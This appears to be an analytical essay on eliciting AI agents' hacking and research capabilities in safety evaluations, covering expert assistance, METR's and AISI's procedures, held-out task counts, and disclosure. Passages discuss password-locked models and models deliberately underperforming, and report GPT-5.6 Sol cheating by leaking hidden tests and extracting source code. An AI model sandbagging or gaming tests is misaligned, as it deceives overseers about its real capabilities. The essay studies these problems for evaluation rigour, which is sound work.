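Several things could explain why strong benchmark scores did not carry over. Benchmarks use questions written by experts, while a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. The models often got details wrong in the DNA assembly task. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image, although they could have used one to ask about what they were seeing. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more prompting alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand technique better than text does.

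The gap between an agent's score and what a novice can do with the agent may be much smaller in hacking than in biology. A novice who can install a hacking agent can let it work alone, so the agent's unaided score is a rough minimum for what the novice could achieve. RAND's finding that people without cyber expertise can solve its CTF tasks with Claude Code is consistent with this. Lab work requires someone to handle the cells, and a good answer does little for a novice who can't carry it out. So in biology, neither an agent's score nor an expert's score with an agent measures what novices would gain.

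Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and the models date from mid-2025. Better scaffolds, easier interfaces or more experienced users could increase the benefit.

### The case for including help

Attackers can steer an agent, so an evaluator who has to match their scaffold and token budget should also match their skill. If the threat model describes two good programmers, a test in which nobody helps the agent past obstacles omits part of what those programmers would contribute.

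Expert help matters most on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent reliably completes nine of them but almost always fails the tenth. Its unaided score is close to zero, about the same as that of an agent that fails at every step. But an attacker who knows how to do the tenth step can use it to complete the whole task.

As with a generous toolkit, help also makes a failure more convincing, especially if an expert has worked with the agent for several days.

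### The case against

The main objection to allowing expert help is that the score then partly reflects the expert's skill. An expert who could have solved the task alone can lead almost any agent to the answer, so the result is weak evidence of the model's own ability. The problem is worse if the helper has read the solution, because even a neutral question can reveal where to look. Comparing the assisted expert with similar experts working without the agent corrects for most of this, but it requires more experts and tasks that none of them has seen.

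Expert help also makes tests more expensive and their results more variable. Suppose scores with the same agent have a standard deviation of 15 points across experts. With four experts, the standard error of the average is at least 7.5 points, however many tasks each one attempts. Reducing it to 3 points would take 25 experts. Few evaluators could afford that for every new model, and models would be difficult to compare over time if the experts were replaced or improved with practice.

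Finally, a success with help can't support a claim that the agent can act alone. An evaluator concerned about rogue deployments needs to know how often an agent gets past an obstacle without help, and a run with even one hint can't be used to measure that directly.

These objections are good reasons to keep the unaided test, but they don't justify leaving help out of a safety case about skilled attackers.

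### Reporting both scores

An evaluator can run the unaided test first and then add expert help only on the tasks the agent failed. This costs much less than providing an expert for every run, and it preserves the unaided score. The Cybench leaderboard is a precedent for publishing both scores, with separate columns for unguided and guided results.

Suppose an agent solves 5 of 50 tasks alone, and 7 after the evaluator fixes broken runs. Retrying the failed tasks brings the total to 8 without help, or 14 with one hint per task. If the danger threshold is 20%, the agent is below it when working alone (16%) and above it with hints (28%). The developer could still argue, with little margin, that the agent can't do the harm by itself, but not that an attacker able to supply those hints would fail. The hints probably account for about six of the 14 successes, since retrying without them brings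 the total to only 8.

The log should record who helped, what they knew about the task, what they said or did, when, and for how long. Without it, readers have to guess what an "AI" score includes. *CAI* (2025), for instance, describes its agent's entry in the "AI vs Human" hacking contest as mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision. That supervision may have made no difference to the result. But Petrov and Volkov found that AI teams in the contest were about as fast as the top human teams, so a few timely suggestions could affect the ranking.

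Engineers can also use a log of the expert's interventions to improve the next scaffold. If the most common intervention is telling the agent to stop repeating a failed command, they can build that check into the software. The expert-assisted score may then give early warning of what the agent could do with a better scaffold and no expert help.

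## How an evaluator can show that the standard was met

A developer that reports a low score also has to persuade outsiders that the evaluators tried hard enough to raise it. No test can prove that a better scaffold doesn't exist, but evaluators can follow a procedure that would probably have exposed a weak one and publish enough detail for others to check their work.

### METR's procedure for sorting failures

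METR (2024) published guidelines on elicitation as part of an example protocol for testing autonomous systems. The guidelines are meant to let evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work.

The evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, then give it the best-performing scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent needs a command line, room to reason, and a way to handle tasks that don't fit in its context. METR supplied some baseline agents but expected laboratories to have much better ones.

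Next, the evaluators run the agent on development tasks and sort its failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Definition | Example from METR | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small, general fix would remove it | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Evaluators fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | It counts as a failure |
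| Tradeoff | It has an easy fix for this task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Evaluators either treat it as spurious or count what remains after work on the development tasks |

The evaluators keep improving the agent until they have dealt with every spurious failure. For other failures, they can stop once they have addressed all the major types, or the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They run the held-out test only after they finish these improvements, using tasks that played no part in the tuning.

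Which failures evaluators classify as spurious can determine whether a model's score reaches the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20% and an agent solves 6 of 50 held-out tasks, or 12%. If five of the failures are spurious and the evaluators count them as successes, the score rises to 22%. If they repair the faults and rerun those five tasks, and the agent solves three, the score is 18%. The first method is quicker and more cautious, but it may exaggerate what the model can do.

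METR offers some tests for telling a spurious failure from a real limitation. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and the mistake should recur in mostly the same direction. For example, a sentence in the prompt might correct an agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but an agent that misjudges difficulty in both directions is harder to fix. By these tests, GPT-5's habit in Codex of ending a run by offering further work to a nonexistent user was a spurious failure.

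Some patterns in the scores should also make evaluators suspicious. A low success rate on easy tasks may mean that elicitation was poor, and a much higher score on the development tasks than on the held-out ones may mean that the scaffold is overfitted. METR also says that evaluators shouldn't lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. It treats a significant drop in the score after such changes as evidence that somebody has gamed the evaluation.

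### The closing declaration

At the end, the evaluators explain why each imperfect run fell short. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so they don't expect another team to beat their score by much. They also declare that their safety margin is large enough to cover gains from further elicitation.

For the first declaration, METR only asks evaluators to say that no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement. They don't have to rule out that a team trying 100 strategies for a week would find one that works. An evaluator who knows little about scaffolds could sign the declaration honestly. Yang and colleagues might reasonably have signed it for GPT-4's 40% on InterCode-CTF in 2023, when they had little reason to expect a ReAct loop to do better.

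For this reason, METR suggests checking the declarations afterwards. A second team would try to improve the model's performance significantly, and someone would later compare the model's actual capabilities with the evaluators' projections. Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF shows how useful a second team can be, although Palisade used newer models. To test the declaration, the second team should use the same model and state its budget, so that readers can tell whether an improvement was easy.

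METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types of failure behave as described. METR still uses the core of the procedure, including the development set and the repair of spurious failures. But for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI supplied part of the declaration. OpenAI knows more about its own agents than METR does, but it also has more to gain from a low score.

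### AISI's checklist and the size of the held-out test

AISI introduced its own elicitation checklist in 2025 because existing methods were inconsistent and often failed to transfer between models and tasks. It wanted its teams to run experiments that they could reproduce and compare. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

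Researchers who follow the checklist choose a baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis to do, and run a pilot study. They keep tuning data separate from test data. They also look for egregious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. AISI asks them to report negative results as well, which saves colleagues from repeating failed ideas. An outside reader could use the same record to see how many approaches the evaluators tried before stopping.

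AISI acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft, and it treats its advice on the more intuitive parts as norms that are still evolving. Two teams could follow every item on the checklist and still build scaffolds of very different quality. A completed checklist is therefore better evidence that a team avoided careless mistakes than that it had good ideas.

More detailed advice on separating the data appears in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, developed. Its main subject is automated tests of models, and it refers readers elsewhere for advice on designing scaffolds, but it says that its practices also apply to many tests of agents. It recommends three sets of tasks with no overlap:

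1. An exploratory set of two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand.
2. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the tasks, for improving prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20 to 30%, which evaluators don't look at until the tuning is finished.

The network calls tuning and testing on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But it presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and following them on a small benchmark can leave too few tasks for an inability argument. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks, so the evaluation set would have about ten. If the model's true success rate is p and the tasks are a random sample, it fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a true rate of 26% would fail all ten about 5% of the time, so ten failures out of ten can't rule out a danger threshold of 20% at the usual 95%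 confidence.

To rule out a 20% success rate, the evaluator needs at least 14 held-out tasks with no success on any of them, and to rule out 5%, it needs at least 59. Making more attempts at the same ten tasks doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. An evaluator with few tasks could tune on a smaller share of them or use a different benchmark for tuning.

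### Checks on the elicitation

A plot of the score against the token budget can show whether the evaluators stopped too soon, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated corporate network. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for the scaffold that produced it, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed command will also have a flat curve.

Reading the transcripts helps to distinguish these cases. Under METR's guidelines, an outside reviewer confirms that every failed run has an explanation and that none of the remaining failures is one the evaluators should have fixed. Five attempts at each of 96 tasks produce 480 transcripts, so if the agent fails 80% of the time, the reviewer has 384 failures to check. The network suggests using language models to search for refusals, cheating and other problems, provided that people check a representative sample of the results.

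Evaluators can also check their setup by running a model whose abilities are known. In 2024, METR proposed doing this with GPT-4 and comparing its score with reasonable expectations. If a model normally solves 60% of a set of tasks but solves only 35% in the evaluator's setup, the setup is probably at fault, though the cause may not be the scaffold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers sometimes serve a degraded version of a model, for example with compressed weights or a shorter context. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate any substantial differences.

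*model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests a similar check for specialised tests, in which the team running them also runs a general benchmark such as SWE-bench. A good score would be evidence that the team's prompts and scaffold are good. This takes little extra work because many published scores are available for comparison. But success on a general benchmark may not carry over to the dangerous task, just as Cybench scores did not predict ARTEMIS's lead on a live network. A scaffold can also suit the known model better than the new one, so this check is more useful for finding a bad setup than for confirming a good one.

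### Models with hidden abilities

Evaluators can make a harder control by hiding an ability on purpose. A password-locked model behaves like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a secret password. The evaluators know how well the model performs with the password, so they can test whether their elicitation recovers that performance without it. METR's guidelines suggest, but don't require, running a whole evaluation on such a model and verifying that the lock doesn't change the final score.

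In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden ability, and could even recover abilities locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. They cautioned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which people may be unable to provide if the model is better at the task than they are.

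*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added a kind of locked model that is more resistant to elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds, but steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the more resistant kind. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

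Hacking tests are more like writing code than answering multiple-choice questions. An outside evaluator who can only change the prompt and scaffold might therefore miss a well-hidden ability. This matters less if the attacker can't fine-tune the model either, because they may never find the ability. But someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model, and a model that hides an ability on purpose could use it without anyone's help.

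A deliberate lock also imperfectly imitates a model that decides to underperform. The researchers lock a whole kind of task, so examples of it are easy to find and train on. A model acting on its own initiative might fail only on the few tasks that matter most, and training on other tasks might not change that behaviour.

For ordinary underelicitation, a planted fault would be a closer test. One team could damage a good scaffold, for example by making it cut off error messages. A second team that doesn't know about the damage could follow its usual procedure. If the second team finds and repairs the fault, readers have direct evidence that its procedure catches such problems. The test doesn't require specially training the model, so even an evaluator with ordinary customer access could run it.

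### How to score cheating

Even with a good scaffold, the result can depend on how evaluators score unusual runs. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

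METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The scoring rule alone therefore determines whether the model appears comparable to an existing one or a huge advance.

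The source of the differences is easier to see with success rates. Suppose 100 runs consist of S honest successes, C cheating runs and F honest failures. The success rate is S/100 if cheating counts as failure, S/(S + F) if the evaluators discard the cheating runs, and (S + C)/100 if cheating counts as success. With S = 30, C = 40 and F = 30, the three rates are 30%, 50% and 70%. Discarding the cheating runs always gives a rate between the other two, or equal to one of them.

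Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Discarding attempts can also remove the most useful evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

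Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. In an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. In a hacking test, the shortcut may itself be evidence of hacking ability, since extracting hidden source code takes some of the same skills as an attack.

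A practical rule is to start with the highest of the three rates. Suppose the danger threshold is 20% and the model succeeds without cheating in 12 of 100 runs. If it cheats in five others, the highest possible rate is 17%, which is below the threshold however the cheating runs are scored. If it cheats in 15, the highest rate is 27%, and the evaluators can't claim that the model is below the threshold until they know how those runs would have gone without the loopholes.

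To find out, evaluators can close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR's 2024 guidelines allow this if a clear bug has made the task different from its specification, or if people now find the task significantly easier than the original human testers did. The guidelines limit reruns because evaluators could otherwise game the result by dismissing inconvenient successes.

### What research papers disclose

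Outsiders can apply these checks only if they know how the evaluators ran the test. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to search 4,766 academic papers that evaluate language models for details of six settings: reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, multi-agent design, and prompting strategy. Of the 3,052 papers they could score, only 36 (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied.

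The share of papers that disclosed a given setting ranged from 71.9% for the prompting strategy to 5.6% for tools. Full disclosure is still rare, though it rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

The audit is only indirect evidence about safety testing. It covers fields such as medicine, education and law, and it excludes papers that evaluate only unreleased models. Full texts were available for about a quarter of the papers that met the audit's criteria, and these were not a random sample. The audit also checks only whether a paper describes a setting, so a paper that disclosed a very poor scaffold could still pass.

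Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the scaffold. They want journals to reject papers that omit any of three core items: the exact model version, the kind of capability claim, and the reasoning mode. Leaving the scaffold out of the core items may be reasonable for a paper about chatbots in medicine, but a safety claim about agents should treat the scaffold as a core item too.

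*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) is a smaller audit that deals directly with agents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe trying to find out why two reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not tell which figure to cite.

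They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each one disclosed the benchmark, scaffold, model settings, costs and types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four papers on older benchmarks that don't involve agents. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the software environment. Several identified a software package by a label that its owner can later move to a different version, so a reader who downloads the package may not get the version used in the test.

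One person did all the audit's scoring, and some of it was debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received a zero for its scaffold because it tested models with a prompt and no agent loop, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor might have marked the scaffold as not applicable. The audit still supports their complaint that readers often can't explain why two scores differ.

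### What developers and government testers disclose

Safety reports differ in which parts of the setup they make clear. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes tests on the Incalmo networks. The Incalmo toolkit is public, so outsiders can attempt a rough version of Anthropic's comparison with a shell agent, although the shell agent's prompts, limits and context management could also affect the score.

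OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives the number of runs per hacking task and reports pass@12, so readers can see how much the score depends on repeated attempts. OpenAI's earlier card for o3-mini describes one scaffold in a single phrase, from which an outsider can't tell what tools the agent had, how much of its history it kept or when it had to stop.

AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview is more informative about the budget. It gives the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts and the average progress, and it shows that the model was still making progress when the tokens ran out. Readers can therefore see one way the score understates the model's capability, even without the scaffold's code. The best report would combine these details with a public scaffold or a detailed description of a private one.

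*model evals for dangerous capabilities* says developers should publish enough about their experiments with people for a third party to roughly replicate them, except for details such as access to the model version and scaffold. That exception would be too broad for tests of agents, because the scaffold may explain the result.

Developers have reasons to keep some details of a scaffold private, since it may be commercially valuable and a good hacking scaffold could help attackers. OpenAI says it may summarise or redact what it publishes about its tests. METR also defends some confidentiality, because it lets developers give outside evaluators technical details that they wouldn't make public. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood this review as a check for confidential information and didn't change any of its conclusions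 as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Disclosure is useful because outsiders can't find faults in a developer's test if they know only the final score. OpenAI, for example, could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on ARC-AGI-3 because it knew how the official scaffold worked. A developer that can't publish its scaffold could still publish the budget, the number of attempts and the main types of failure, and give the code to a second team in confidence.

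### A checklist applied to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The table applies the checks above to what METR published in its post:

| Question | What METR published | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluators define the dangerous ability and a score that would indicate it? | The ability and OpenAI's threshold, but no corresponding time horizon | Partly |
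| Did they test suitable versions of the model? | Access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning | Yes |
| Did they compare strong scaffolds? | A cheating rate from ReAct and a mention of OpenAI's guide to setting up Codex, but no comparison | Not shown |
| Did the score level off as the budget grew? | No budget curve | Not shown |
| Did they explain the failures? | Examples of cheating, but no breakdown of honest failures | Partly |
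| Did the result hold under different scoring rules? | Estimates from 11.3 to over 270 hours | No |
| Did they leave a margin for better elicitation? | No figure | Not shown |
| Did they declare that they knew of no easy improvement, and did a second team check? | Neither | Not shown |

"Not shown" doesn't mean that METR skipped the step, but a reader of the post can't use a comparison that isn't in it.

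By these standards, the time-horizon test doesn't establish that the model lacked the ability. METR didn't claim that it did, and relied instead on other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This argument is reasonable, but it would fail if evaluators had underestimated all of these models in the same way. It also depends on which scaffolds were used to produce the benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and METR's post doesn't identify those scaffolds.

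METR's finding on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier does better on the checklist. METR gave one main estimate of the time horizon, compared its own scaffold with Codex, and obtained OpenAI's assurance about elicitation. It also had less to prove, because it had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a risk from automated AI research. It judged that the new model was such an increment, with a time horizon in line with the trend and no risk-critical changes in its design, its training incentives or what it could access. Any mistake in the earlier evaluation carries over to this kind of argument, but the argument requires a less precise estimate of the new model's limit.

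OpenAI's September 2026 figures on how often people helped its agents with research tasks are consistent with METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. This retrospective check is rough because the figures may cover several models.

A better check would be to close the loopholes that the model exploited and rerun the long tasks in both ReAct and Codex, raising the budget until the scores level off. This one experiment would address the scaffold, the budget and the scoring rule. METR would still need to say what time horizon would count as dangerous.
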